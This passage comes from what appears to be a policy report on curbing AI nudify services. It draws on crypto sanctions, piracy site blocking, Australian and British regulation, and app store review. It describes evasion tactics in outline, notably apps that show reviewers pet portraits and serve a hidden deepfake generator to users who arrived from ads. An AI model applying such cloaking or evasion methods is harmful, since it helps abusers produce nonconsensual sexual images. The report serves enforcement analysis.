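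Yet one company, Titan, offset nearly all of these refusals. Before the ruling, roughly 1.4 percent of blocks contained a Tornado Cash transaction, according to the study's trend line. Afterward the share fell by about 0.2 percentage points, an effect barely distinguishable from chance. Without Titan and another builder, Faith, the fall would have been 0.8 points. Titan made only about a tenth of all blocks, but those blocks carried most of the traffic its competitors turned away.

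Brownworth and colleagues read this as a sign of fragility, because Tornado Cash had come to depend heavily on one builder. Block building has since become even more concentrated, with two builders making more than 80 percent of blocks in 2024 and 2025. But a builder is easy to replace, because anyone can become one and proposers can assemble their own blocks. If Titan had stopped, Tornado Cash users would probably have faced longer waits until somebody else took its place.

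The proposers never changed their behavior. *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025) reports that the two largest proposers, with about 40 percent of blocks, accepted Tornado Cash transactions throughout, while some others never did. Money does not explain the difference, since blocks with such transactions paid 15 to 23 percent less in priority fees, the tips users add to get transactions through. The full study attributes the proposers' stance to philosophical reasons. Indifference would explain it just as well, because a proposer that accepts the best offer without checking what is in the block would also accept Tornado Cash transactions.

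### The courts and the developers

Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury over its sanctions on the service, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled for them. American sanctions law lets the government block foreigners' "property". The court held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts are not property because nobody can own them or exclude others from using them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024). The users had not challenged the sanctions on the parts of Tornado Cash that somebody could still change, so the ruling left open how the law applies to those.

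The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on March 21, 2025. It called the removal an exercise of discretion and cited "novel legal and policy issues" in its announcement, which is quoted in WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025).

Prosecutors meanwhile charged the developers of Tornado Cash. A Dutch court convicted Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He appealed. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted another developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. The delisting of Tornado Cash does not resolve the sanctions charge, because that charge concerns the Lazarus Group, which is still on the sanctions list.

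Prosecutors want to retry Storm on both undecided charges. They asked for October 2026, but the judge moved the retrial to April 26, 2027, because she had not yet ruled on his request for an acquittal, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). His one conviction carries up to five years in prison. DeFi Education Fund, an industry advocacy group, notes that the judge could sentence him before or after the retrial.

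The law is much more settled for a mixing service that somebody runs by hand. Bitcoin Fog took customers' coins into its own accounts and sent back different ones. Investigators traced it to Roman Sterlingov, and an appeals court in Washington has upheld his conviction, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. Storm argues that he wrote software and never controlled anyone's money. Prosecutors respond that he and his partners also ran the website and profited from the service.

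### Exchanges: Binance and Garantex

The United States has required exchanges to verify customers and report suspicious payments since 2013. Binance, the largest exchange in the world, took American customers for years without doing so properly. Until August 2021, a person could open an account with just an email address and withdraw up to two bitcoins a day, then worth tens of thousands of dollars.

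In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to breaking American money-laundering and sanctions laws. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion, leave the American market completely, and let outside monitors examine its records for several years. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, also pleaded guilty, resigned as chief executive and served four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

Binance had long claimed to have no headquarters, but the American government still had leverage over it because the company needed banks, wanted to keep its many lawful customers, and had executives who wanted to travel. The settlement was not meant to put Binance out of business, and Binance was still the largest exchange two years later. It is hard to say how much crime the settlement prevented. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists found that between July 2024 and July 2025, when the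 monitors were already in place, accounts at Binance received at least $400 million from Huione, a Cambodian financial group that American officials accuse of laundering money for scammers.

Garantex had much less to lose. It was registered in Estonia but operated mainly from Moscow, and the United States sanctioned it in April 2022 for handling money from ransomware gangs and illegal online markets. It kept operating for almost three more years. American prosecutors say it changed its wallet addresses every day so that other exchanges would not recognize its payments, and that it had handled at least $96 billion in transactions since 2019.

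In March 2025, American, German and Finnish authorities seized Garantex's domains and servers, and Tether froze about $28 million of USDT in the exchange's accounts. These actions led Garantex to suspend its service within a day, after three years of sanctions alone had failed to stop it. Police in India arrested one of its administrators the following week.

The success was brief, because within weeks customers were getting their balances back at a new exchange called Grinex, which the U.S. government says Garantex employees had set up. By the time the government sanctioned Grinex in August 2025, it had handled billions of dollars. The customers' balances had moved there in A7A5, a coin that a company in Kyrgyzstan issues and backs with rubles in a Russian bank. Tether could freeze USDT when American officials asked, but the issuer of A7A5 had no reason to listen to them. The tracing company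 Chainalysis counted more than $93 billion of A7A5 transactions in its first year. The same coins can change hands many times, so the real sums were smaller, but there was plainly a lot of demand for a coin that Washington could not freeze.

An anonymous AI operator could not easily repeat this, because Garantex's owners had a Russian bank, a large group of Russian businesses shut out of ordinary finance, and a government that tolerated them. A nudify site with customers in Ohio or Manchester has to accept coins that those customers can buy.

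### Freezing dollar-backed coins

A cryptocurrency address can still be used after it is put on a sanctions list. Boss and Bodó compared transactions involving sanctioned Ethereum addresses before and after each listing. The average number more than doubled, from about 12 in the five days before to 26 in the five days after, possibly because owners were moving their money out. Over 50 days, there was no significant difference.

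A freeze by the issuer avoids this problem. Tether said in February 2026 that it had frozen about $4.2 billion of USDT over links to crime, $3.5 billion of it since the start of 2023. Circle freezes far less. AMLBot, which sells compliance software, found that from 2023 to 2025 Tether froze $3.3 billion at about 7,300 addresses, while Circle froze $109 million at 372. Tether often acts on a police request, while Circle generally waits for a court order or a sanctions listing. The GENIUS Act, a US law of July 2025, requires the issuers it licenses to be able to freeze coins when they receive a lawful order.

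These are large sums, but Chainalysis estimates that criminal addresses received at least $154 billion in 2025, mostly in stablecoins. Most criminal money therefore moves on before anyone freezes it. Even Tether's procedure gives targets some warning, because several officers have to approve a freeze and the first approval is visible on the blockchain before the freeze takes effect. AMLBot calculated that targets had moved about $78 million during such gaps.

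The power to freeze can also affect people whose coins the issuer never freezes. *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026), a study of block building on a blockchain associated with Binance, describes traders who avoid some transactions because a coin's rules might stop them halfway. A freeze is also hard to contest. The holder of a frozen bank account can usually complain to a regulator in their own country, but a person in Nigeria or Vietnam whose USDT is frozen has to persuade a foreign company with which they have no contract.

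A freeze is most useful against an AI service when the operator saves its earnings in one place. An operator that cashes out every week leaves little to freeze. The investigator also has to know the operator's current wallet address.

### China's mining ban

In Bitcoin, machines known as miners race to solve a calculation, rather than being chosen by lot as validators, and the winner adds the next block and earns new coins. The race uses a great deal of electricity, so large mining operations gather where power is cheap. They fill halls with noisy machines, which officials can find fairly easily. Early in 2021, almost half of the world's bitcoin mining took place in China.

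In May 2021 the Chinese government announced a crackdown, and one province after another ordered miners to shut down. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance uses the internet addresses of miners in large pools to estimate where mining takes place. It estimated that China's share fell from 44 percent in May to zero in July. The computing power of the whole network dropped by about half.

The computing power used to mine Bitcoin returned to its old level around the end of the year. Owners had shipped their machines abroad or sold them, and miners in other countries expanded. The American share rose from 17 percent in April to 35 percent in August, and Kazakhstan's reached 18 percent, which strained that country's power grid. Bitcoin kept working throughout, though more slowly for a few weeks.

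The Cambridge estimate of China's share of mining, which had fallen to zero, jumped back to 22 percent in September 2021. So many machines cannot have returned in one month, and the researchers thought that miners had hidden their location all summer and then become less careful. The mining-data company Hashrate Index still put China's share at about 14 percent in late 2025. China's government, which has few legal limits on its power, got rid of perhaps two-thirds of the country's mining, an industry that is easy to see, and worldwide the displacement was complete within months.

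### What carries over to AI

Governments had the most control over cryptocurrency where it connected to ordinary business. Exchanges and stablecoin issuers had money or licenses to lose, and even a program that nobody could switch off lost three-quarters of its deposits after the sanctions. The same approach could work against an AI service that sells access for cryptocurrency, because its operator eventually has to pay for servers and will probably want some of the profit in dollars or euros. It could also slow networks that pay computer owners in tokens, since most owners cannot pay their electricity bills in those tokens.

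A person who has downloaded a model, by contrast, has nothing to convert. Tornado Cash became less useful with each depositor who left, but a model on a home computer works just as well if every other user gives up. Driving away the public might still reduce the number of people who improve the model or write software for it, but that would take effect slowly and only on later versions.

The experience with Ethereum validators is discouraging for any plan that relies on most of an industry refusing a customer. When the customer can easily try one supplier after another, refusal by 80 percent of them delays it by only a minute. Renting a server is slower than resubmitting a transaction, so partial cooperation among cloud companies should cause longer delays than it did on Ethereum. But an operator needs only one company to accept it, and it can stay with that company for months.

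China's 2021 mining ban suggests that large computing sites are easy to close and that their work then moves elsewhere. This matters more for training and running the largest models than for nudify sites, which need little hardware. AI chips may be harder to move than mining machines were, because the United States restricts their export and they need fast connections and elaborate cooling. A country that closed its AI data centers would probably lose the industry, but its citizens could still use foreign services over the internet.

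Enforcement against AI also lacks the public record that made Tornado Cash easy to study. Officials could list the addresses of its pools, companies could check payments against the list, and economists could count the deposits each week. Nobody keeps a public count of how many pictures a nudify site makes or how often people run a downloaded model.

The appeals ruling is a doubtful guide to how American courts would treat open-weight models. It rested on the wording of one sanctions law and on a program that anyone can use on a network nobody owns. A model always runs on a computer whose owner can turn it off. Developers also usually release the weights under a license, which implies that they own something. Storm's case may prove more relevant, since it concerns how far people who publish software are responsible for what strangers do with it. Matthew Galeotti, then a senior Justice Department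 official, said in August 2025 that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. A developer who releases a model and has no further role would have a better defense than one who also runs the website and takes a share of the sales.

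## Blocking websites: the record from piracy

A government that cannot cut off an operator's money can still try to block the operator's site. For more than a decade, film studios, record companies and sports leagues have asked courts to block pirate sites. Like nudify sites, these often have anonymous owners and usually have servers abroad, and a copy can be online within hours. Economists have also tracked what visitors to blocked pirate sites did next, which provides better evidence than any yet available for AI services.

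### Four methods and how they fail

A browser looks up a site's numerical address on a name server, usually one run by the user's internet provider, and then connects to that address. An authority can interfere with either step, with the domain name, or with the search results that lead people to the site.

A government can take away a website's domain name by ordering the registrar, or the registry that manages all names with a given ending, to suspend it or hand it over. The name then stops working worldwide, but the operator can attach a new one to the same server, as the poker companies did in 2011. A seizure can also take down many sites besides its target. In February 2011, American officials pursuing child abuse images seized mooo.com, a domain under which members of the public could set up their own sites. About 84,000 sites went down, and their visitors saw a notice about child pornography.

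An authority can instead order internet providers to program their name servers to give a false answer, or none, when a customer looks up a listed domain name. This method is cheap, and Norway uses it against foreign gambling sites. It affects only customers who use their provider's name servers, so authorities have begun to pursue the companies that run large public ones, such as Google and Cloudflare. It also blocks everything under the domain name, including any lawful pages.

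Blocking a site's numerical address works no matter which name server the customer uses. But thousands of sites may share one address, especially if they use the same content delivery network (CDN), and an operator can move its site to a new address without visitors noticing.

Search engines can also remove a site from their results, which mainly makes it harder for newcomers to discover.

| Method | Who carries it out | Where it applies | Main weakness | Lawful sites at risk |
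|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the domain name | Registrar or registry | Worldwide | The operator buys another name | Others under the same name |
| False answers from name servers | Internet provider or public name server | The provider's customers | Customers can use a different name server | Others under the same name |
| Blocking the numerical address | Internet provider | The provider's customers | The operator moves to another address | Everyone who shares the address |
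| Removal from search results | Search engine | Usually one country | Visitors who know the address | Few, if the list is accurate |

The Technology Policy Institute's *The Effectiveness of Site Blocking as an Anti-Piracy Strategy* distinguishes blocking a site from closing it, because the pirated material remains online and technically skilled people in the country can still reach it. A block can therefore succeed only by deterring people who would not make much effort to get around it.

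### Closing Megaupload and kino.to

Even closing a site does not necessarily stop its visitors from pirating films. In June 2011 police raided the operators of kino.to, then the most popular site in Germany for streaming pirated films, and shut it down. *Catch Me If You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) studied the browsing records of several thousand German internet users. Piracy among people who had used kino.to fell by about 30 percent over the next four weeks, but their use of licensed film sites rose by only 2.5 percent. New pirate sites soon replaced kino.to and split its audience, so the next enforcement campaign would have had to target several sites instead of one.

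Megaupload, a much larger site where people stored and shared files, closed in January 2012 when American prosecutors seized its domains and charged its owners. *Gone in 60 Seconds* (Danaher and Smith, 2014) compared weekly digital film sales from two studios across 12 countries. Sales rose most where Megaupload had been most popular, as they should have if the closure affected them. The paper estimates that the two studios' digital revenue over the following 18 weeks was 6.5 to 8.5 percent higher than it would have been without the closure.

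However, the closure of Megaupload reduced box office revenue on average. In *Piracy and Box Office Movie Revenues* (2017), Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer compared films that had been on Megaupload with films that had not, and found that only films that opened in many cinemas gained. The paper suggests that people who pirated smaller films had been recommending them to others. Lost sales are thus an imperfect measure of piracy, and the studies that track people's browsing are more useful for judging what blocking an AI service might do.

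### One site against many in Britain

British courts ordered the country's large internet providers to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 more piracy sites in late 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, treated these as three experiments and used records of the sites a panel of British internet users visited.

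The orders covered most of the country, so the researchers had no large comparison group of similar people whose providers had not blocked the sites. They instead compared people by how much they had used the sites before the block, because it would greatly affect regular visitors but not people who had never visited. If the two groups had followed similar trends before the block and only the regular visitors changed their habits afterward, the block probably caused the change.

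| Sites blocked | Effect on piracy | Effect on legal viewing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2012 | Little change, as visitors moved to other pirate sites | None found |
| 19 in 2013 | A significant fall | Use of paid streaming sites rose by about 12% |
| 53 in 2014 | A 22% fall among people who had used the blocked sites | Use of subscription sites rose by 7–12% |

After the 2012 block, some people also turned to virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a connection through another company's servers and can hide its destination from the internet provider. Research in the Netherlands, where providers blocked The Pirate Bay the same year, likewise found no lasting effect on downloading. A Dutch appeals court lifted that block in January 2014, partly because it had not worked, though later rulings restored it.

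*Website Blocking Revisited* (Danaher, Smith and Telang, 2016) gives the most detailed figures for 2014. Visits to the 53 blocked sites fell by 90 percent, visits to unblocked pirate sites did not rise, and total piracy among the affected users fell by 22 percent. These figures imply that the blocked sites had supplied only about a quarter of those users' piracy (0.22 / 0.90 = 24 percent), so most of it continued elsewhere. The paper discloses that the film industry's trade association gave unrestricted funding to the researchers' program at Carnegie Mellon University. But the same team also reported that the 2012 block had failed, which makes it harder to dismiss the research as advocacy.

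### Why the number of sites matters

People who pirate films often know more than one site. Suppose a viewer knows three, and each has the same independent chance of being blocked. The viewer has to look for another source only if all three are blocked.

| Share of sites blocked | Chance that all three are blocked |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 73% |

Blocking only a few sites therefore achieves almost nothing, and each further block has more effect than the last. In practice, courts choose the most popular sites, which helps because people are likely to know them. The remaining sites may also be slower, have fewer films or carry more malicious advertising, and some viewers will decide that a subscription is less trouble.

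Better legal services, rather than the number of sites blocked, may explain part of the difference between the three British waves. Netflix had opened in Britain only four months before the 2012 block and had far more to offer by 2014. Visitors to nudify sites have no lawful substitute, which could make them more persistent or lead casual visitors to give up.

### Evidence since 2024

The same research group found in 2024 that blocking many sites in India and Brazil raised visits to legal video services by roughly 3 to 8 percent. This agrees with the British results and extends them to countries where people have less money for subscriptions.

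Larger figures appear in political debate. At a congressional hearing in June 2026, Chris Floyd of the film company Amblin Entertainment said that traffic to targeted pirate sites had dropped by 70 percent in Portugal, and cited a 25 percent decrease in one year in Australia, according to IPWatchdog's *House IP Subcommittee, Witnesses Urge Action on Site Blocking Mechanism, NO FAKES* (2026). The Portuguese figure measures only visits to sites that providers had blocked. In Britain in 2014, such visits fell by 90 percent, but total piracy among the affected users fell by less than a quarter.

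*90th Minute* (Sommese et al., 2025) examined Italy's much faster system, and its findings were less encouraging. Illegal streamers kept moving to new IP addresses, which are plentiful. The old addresses stayed blocked, so whoever rented them next was blocked too.

### Over-blocking in Italy and Spain

A pirated football match loses most of its value when the game ends, so sports leagues want blocks within minutes. Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, launched its Piracy Shield system in February 2024. Rights holders enter domain names and IP addresses into it, and internet providers have 30 minutes to block them, without a judge reviewing the entries first.

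Within weeks, the system had blocked an address belonging to the CDN Cloudflare. Many unrelated businesses and charities shared that address and went offline in Italy for several hours. In October 2024 the system blocked a domain that Google Drive uses to deliver files, so people across the country could not download their own documents. Sommese and colleagues later found that Piracy Shield had made hundreds of lawful websites unreachable, and many of the owners probably did not know why they had lost their Italian visitors.

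The Italian authorities have mostly responded by extending the system. In late 2024, Parliament changed the law so that providers could block addresses used predominantly, rather than only, for piracy. One of AGCOM's commissioners, Elisa Giomi, publicly called for the system's suspension. AGCOM instead fined Cloudflare more than €14 million in January 2026 for refusing to apply the blocks on its public name server. By then, Piracy Shield had disabled more than 65,000 domain names and about 14,000 numerical addresses. AGCOM said its orders did not endanger lawful sites because the listed addresses served only pirates, but that is hard to reconcile with the Google Drive case.

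In Spain, a commercial judge in Barcelona allowed LaLiga, the top football league, in December 2024 to have internet providers block addresses that carried pirated matches. From February 2025 the blocks included addresses that many Cloudflare customers share, and ordinary websites stopped working on match days. In April the blocks reached Vercel, which reported that two of its addresses were unreachable and that the affected customers included the software company Tinybird and *Hello!* magazine.

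LaLiga replied that Cloudflare knowingly shielded pirates behind its lawful customers and had refused to cooperate. Cloudflare and RootedCON, a group of Spanish security professionals, asked the judge to cancel the order. The judge refused in March 2025, finding that they had not proved any harm. Requiring such proof puts a heavy burden on the owner of a small shop, who would have to notice the block, identify its cause and document the lost sales before the next match.

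Of the 181 AI nudify sites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's survey, 132 used Cloudflare or Vercel. A government that blocked them by numerical address would risk also blocking lawful sites that share those addresses, as happened in Spain. Blocking their domain names would be much safer, since few nudify sites share a name with anything lawful.

### The Supreme Court and the American bills

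American copyright owners long tried to make internet providers act against piracy by suing them. Their best result was a $1 billion jury verdict against the provider Cox Communications, which had kept serving subscribers after repeated notices that they were downloading music illegally. On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously threw out that verdict. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a provider is now liable for its customers' infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or offers a service tailored to it, and not merely because it knows that some customers will infringe.

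The music companies had argued that this would make part of a 1998 law pointless. That law protects providers from copyright damages if, among other things, they have a policy of disconnecting repeat infringers. The Court answered that the protection is only a defense and creates no liability. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win, but warned that providers would have little reason to keep complying with the 1998 law if they no longer faced a realistic risk of being sued.

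The case was about disconnecting customers, not blocking sites, and it concerns only copyright. But it weakens one of the main ways to get an intermediary to act in the United States. The Congressional Research Service expects copyright suits against AI companies and online marketplaces to become harder to win too. Congress could reverse the ruling by writing a broader standard into the Copyright Act.

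A court can order a provider to block a site without deciding that the provider has done anything wrong. Two bills introduced in September 2026 would let courts issue such orders against foreign pirate sites. The DEFEND IP Act has sponsors from both parties in both chambers. Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren's *Lofgren, Cline, Tillis, Coons, Blackburn, and Schiff Lead Bipartisan Bill* (2026) concedes that earlier proposals lacked due process and threatened lawful sites, and promises that every order would go through a court. Representative Darrell Issa introduced the rival American Copyright Protection Act.

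Both bills use the same two steps, according to Van der Sar's *Unified U.S. Site Blocking Bill Targets ISPs and DNS Resolvers*. A copyright owner first asks a federal court to declare a site a foreign piracy site. Under the DEFEND IP Act, the site's operator has 20 days to respond, but the court can proceed without a response. The owner then asks for a blocking order, and the court considers whether blocking would be feasible and effective and whether a less burdensome measure would work. An order lasts a year, and the court can update it when the site moves.

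| | DEFEND IP Act | American Copyright Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Internet providers | Those with at least 50,000 subscribers | Covered |
| Public name servers | Those with over $100 million in annual revenue | Covered |
| VPN companies | Exempt if they offer nothing else | Those with over 100,000 American users |
| Compensation for sites blocked by mistake | None | Up to $250,000 |

Van der Sar reports the threshold for VPN companies in Issa's bill in *U.S. Site Blocking Bill Adds VPNs to the List of Blocking Intermediaries*, and notes that the bill does not explain how such a company should block access only "from the United States". Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, objects on similar grounds to how both bills treat public name servers, because a false answer on a server used worldwide would block the site worldwide. *Site Blocking Would Break More Than Piracy* (Butler, 2026),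 written on behalf of libraries, start-ups and civil liberties groups, calls the whole mechanism broken. The film and music industries support the DEFEND IP Act.

Both bills expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Issa is retiring, and Senator Thom Tillis, who leads the DEFEND IP Act in the Senate, is not running again, so neither could reintroduce his bill. Both bills cover only copyright piracy, so a court could not use them to block a nudify site for making sexual images.

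### Australia and the nudify sites

Australia has done the most to test these powers on AI websites. In September 2025 its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, sent an official warning to a British company that ran three of the world's most widely used nudify services. The three services together received about 100,000 visits a month from Australians, and students had used them to make sexual images of classmates. One advertised an option for "schoolgirl" images. According to eSafety, the company then withdrew all three from Australia. eSafety also persuaded the model repository Hugging Face to change its terms.

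The three services later returned under a new owner and with age checks. The checks satisfied the rules, but an adult who passes them can still upload a photograph of a colleague or a teenager.

New industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require AI services to keep children away from pornography. The Commissioner wrote to another popular nudify service, based in Argentina, and got no reply. On May 20 she issued a formal direction giving it 14 days to introduce age checks. eSafety's *Direction to comply* (2026) lists two breaches, letting users generate pornography without an age check and letting them view it without one. If the provider ignored the direction, the Commissioner could seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million and order search engines to delist the site.

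The threat of delisting probably mattered more than the penalty. A fine is hard to collect from a company in Argentina that does not answer letters, whereas Google and Microsoft, which would do the delisting, have offices in Australia. The Commissioner did not have to use either. On June 26, she announced that the service and two associated ones had shut out Australians until they had proper age checks. Their front pages were still visible but blurred, and nobody could log in. She had sent a direction to one more service earlier that month, and it had promised to comply. eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia* counts seven services, the most widely used in the country, that had either left or taken steps to follow the rules.

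This is a better result than most piracy campaigns achieve, and it caused no known over-blocking, because the operators did the blocking themselves. They also lost little income by doing so. The Argentine service had about 50,000 Australian visits a month. If it had five million worldwide, Australia would account for 1 percent of its traffic, and few businesses would risk their place in search results to keep that share. A demand from the United States would affect far more of its income, so the operator would have more reason to resist.

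Some users also seem to have moved from one service to another. When it issued the May direction, eSafety (2026) noted that Australian traffic to the Argentine service had risen sharply over the previous six months, reaching nearly 40,000 visits in March. The increase began around the time the three British-run services withdrew. If all those visits came from their former users, the Argentine service had picked up two-fifths of the lost traffic. The true share may be much lower, since nudify services were growing anyway, but other sites may also have gained visitors. At least 170 other nudify sites exist, and the Commissioner has not published figures for the whole market.

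On November 25, 2026, Australia passed a broader law that requires internet companies to deal proactively with harmful content and features or risk fines of up to 5 percent of global revenue, according to Reuters' *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026). The law also addresses the weakness of the age checks. A September draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), would let the Commissioner act against any app or website that people mainly use to make fake nude images, whether or not it checks ages. App stores and search engines would have 24 hours to remove the app or website and any links to it or advertising for it. Providers could appeal to a tribunal. The new powers are now in effect, and Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* describes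 them as covering both removal and blocking notices.

The draft also allowed the Commissioner to demand the removal of "information about" a nudify site. Read literally, that phrase could include a newspaper investigation or advice for victims, so the effect will depend largely on how she uses the power.

### How much delisting could reach

Data from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue allow a rough estimate of how much traffic nudify sites could lose if search engines stopped listing them. Of the 161 million visits to the ten busiest sites over three months, 84.5 million were direct, 40.3 million came from unpaid search results and 26 million came from links on other websites.

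| Assumption | Visits lost | Share of all visits |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the people who came from search give up | 20 million | 12.5% |
| All of them give up | 40 million | 25% |
| So does everyone who came from links on other sites | 66 million | 41% |
| In the long run, returning visitors dwindle too | 85 million | 53% |

The second row shows the most that delisting could achieve immediately, because some people search for a site they already know to save time and would probably find it another way. The third row also matters because the institute found articles linking to nudify tools among the top results on every search engine it tested. If search engines delisted those articles too, the tools would lose some of their traffic from links.

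The last row accounts for how direct visitors first found the sites. Search supplied 53 percent of the visits that were not direct. If the same share of direct visitors first found the sites through search, removing search would eventually reduce their number by 53 percent too. This assumption is optimistic, because some would have heard about a site from a friend, and others would find it through social media once search no longer worked.

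All these figures also depend on search engines delisting every nudify site. If they removed only the ten busiest, users would see the next ten. An experiment by Sivan, Smith and Telang supports the idea that search results influence casual users. People looking for a film were more likely to choose a legal copy when the researchers made pirate links less prominent, including people initially inclined to pirate. For nudify sites, the equivalent would be search results showing news reports and advice for victims.

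An order from one country would affect only visits from that country. Britain accounted for 3.1 million of the 161 million visits. If British visitors find the sites in the same way as everyone else, delisting there would have prevented at most about 775,000 visits over the three months.

### British and European powers

Under Britain's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can seek two kinds of court order when a service breaks the rules and fines or warnings have not worked. A service restriction order applies to companies that support the service, including advertising networks, search engines and payment companies. An access restriction order requires internet providers or app stores to keep people in Britain from reaching it. Ofcom can seek an access restriction order only if a service restriction order has failed to prevent significant harm or probably would fail. Trying service restrictions first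 makes sense given Spain's experience, because withdrawing a service's advertising does not knock anyone else offline.

Ofcom has usually started with the operator. In November 2025 it fined the company behind one nudify site £50,000 for having no effective age checks, and the company made the site unavailable in Britain. But on April 1, 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could reach 163 of the 181 sites it checked from Britain. Only two of the 163 verified visitors' ages, although Britain had required such checks on pornographic sites since July 2025. Of the rest, 61 asked visitors to click a button saying they were adults, and 100 did not ask. Investigating these sites one by one would take years. A single court application covering many of them would be closer to the approach that worked against piracy in 2013 and 2014, provided the court accepted evidence about each site.

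Since December 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems for making nonconsensual sexual images of real people and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Legislators added the ban through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. Fines for prohibited systems can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual revenue, and the higher limit applies to large companies.

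An anonymous operator in the Seychelles can ignore the European ban as easily as it ignored earlier laws. However, the Act relies on the EU's general rules for dangerous products. If nothing else will remove a serious risk, these rules let national authorities order an operator to take down the offending page and, if it refuses, require internet companies to restrict access to the site. Each country has its own authority, so a site could be blocked in France and available in Belgium.

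## App stores

British and Australian regulators can act against phone apps as well as websites, and for apps they have far fewer companies to deal with. Outside China, Apple's App Store and Google Play supply most of the apps people install. Apple and Google have offices in most rich countries, prohibit nudify apps, and can remove an app worldwide within hours. They score well on legal reach and concentration, but in 2026 they had great difficulty recognizing the apps that broke their rules.

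### What a store controls

To publish an app, a developer opens an account with the store, provides a name and payment details, and submits the app for review. Apple and Google both use automated checks and human reviewers. They also influence who finds an approved app, because they run the store's search engine and sell advertisements in the results. They display an age rating and usually process payments made inside the app, of which they keep up to 30 percent. Apple has argued in antitrust cases that this commission partly pays for review, according to 9to5Mac.

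| Control | What the store can do | How a service may escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer account | Close it and remove all the developer's apps | Publish under another name |
| Review | Reject the app before release | Show the reviewer something harmless |
| Search and advertising | Hide the app from people looking for it | Appear under ordinary terms, or advertise elsewhere |
| In-app payment | Stop collecting money for the app | Charge customers on a website |
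| Removal | Prevent new downloads | Keep serving people who have the app |
| Disabling installed copies | Stop the app from opening | Move users to a website |

Stores seldom use their power to disable apps already installed on people's phones. Steve Jobs confirmed in 2008 that Apple could do this, and Google remotely deleted malicious apps from Android phones in 2011. Both companies have mostly reserved this power for software that harms the person who installed it. An ordinary removal only takes the app out of the store. This seriously limits its effect on a nudify app, because the developer's server makes the pictures and continues to answer requests from every phone that has the app.

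### How an app can change after approval

In November 2026 the magazine WIRED reported on more than 400 linked apps and domains that posed as pet portrait makers, language tutors and fitness coaches. Some users got a hidden tool that turned uploaded photographs into sexual images and videos. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the non-profit AI Forensics, had taken the apps' code apart to see how this worked. The process, as Patel (2026) describes it in *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds*, was roughly as follows:

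1. The developer submits an app that loads its content from a website the developer runs.
2. A reviewer opens the app, sees pet portraits and approves it.
3. A customer downloads the app, which sends the developer's server the phone's language, an identifier and a note of where the customer came from.
4. The server sends back either the pet portraits or the hidden generator.

The researchers did not find every condition that opened the hidden version. One seems to have been that the customer had clicked an advertisement for deepfakes on Facebook or Instagram, which a reviewer at Apple would not have done.

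The program on the phone stays the same, so the store never receives a new version to review. A store could not reasonably ban apps that load content from a server, since news, shopping and banking apps all do so.

In a statement quoted by Gangwar (2026) in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, Apple blamed the developers, saying that the apps had complied with its rules during review and that the developers later replaced the content of the websites behind them. Apple can catch a change like that, which affects every user, by opening the app again a week later. Bouchaud's account is slightly different. If the server picks a version for each person, as he describes, Apple could check every day and still see only the pet content. Its staff would have to arrive as customers do, by clicking the advertisements. Card networks used a similar method when they sent dummy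 payments to gambling sites. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, already publishes a searchable library of its ads.

Removing individual apps probably did the operator little harm. In September 2026 the researchers found 27 of the apps on Google Play, with more than 350,000 downloads in total. One had over 100,000, so the rest averaged fewer than 10,000 each. Google had removed most of them before WIRED contacted it, and Apple removed 19 after receiving the details. But the network had been publishing apps for about a year, at times dozens in a week, according to the WIRED article quoted in Tsai's *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (2026). An operator with that many approved apps in reserve can replace a removed one almost immediately.

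The network may have depended more on Meta than on either store's search engine. Bouchaud said the network had bought tens of thousands of Meta ads under false names. Meta told WIRED it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and blocked 209 apps from advertising, but similar ads and apps were still appearing when the investigation ended. The researchers traced the apps to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong.

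### Four accounts for a 13-year-old

Many apps do not need to hide anything from reviewers. The Tech Transparency Project, which investigates large technology companies, published a test on October 19 in *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026). It set up two Apple accounts and two Google accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy in the United States. One account in each pair had parental controls meant to limit him to apps rated for his age and require a parent's approval for every download.

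The researchers used each account to search for 14 terms, ranging from "nudify" to "AI photo editor". They downloaded the first 15 apps in each set of results, including sponsored ones, and tested them with AI-generated photographs of women who do not exist. Depending on the app, they asked it to undress a clothed woman or to swap her face with a naked woman's.

Both stores blocked searches for four of the terms, and Apple blocked a fifth. That left at most 135 results on each Apple account and 150 on each Google account, and popular apps must have appeared under several terms. The researchers still counted 135 different nudify apps, so the stores had missed more than a few.

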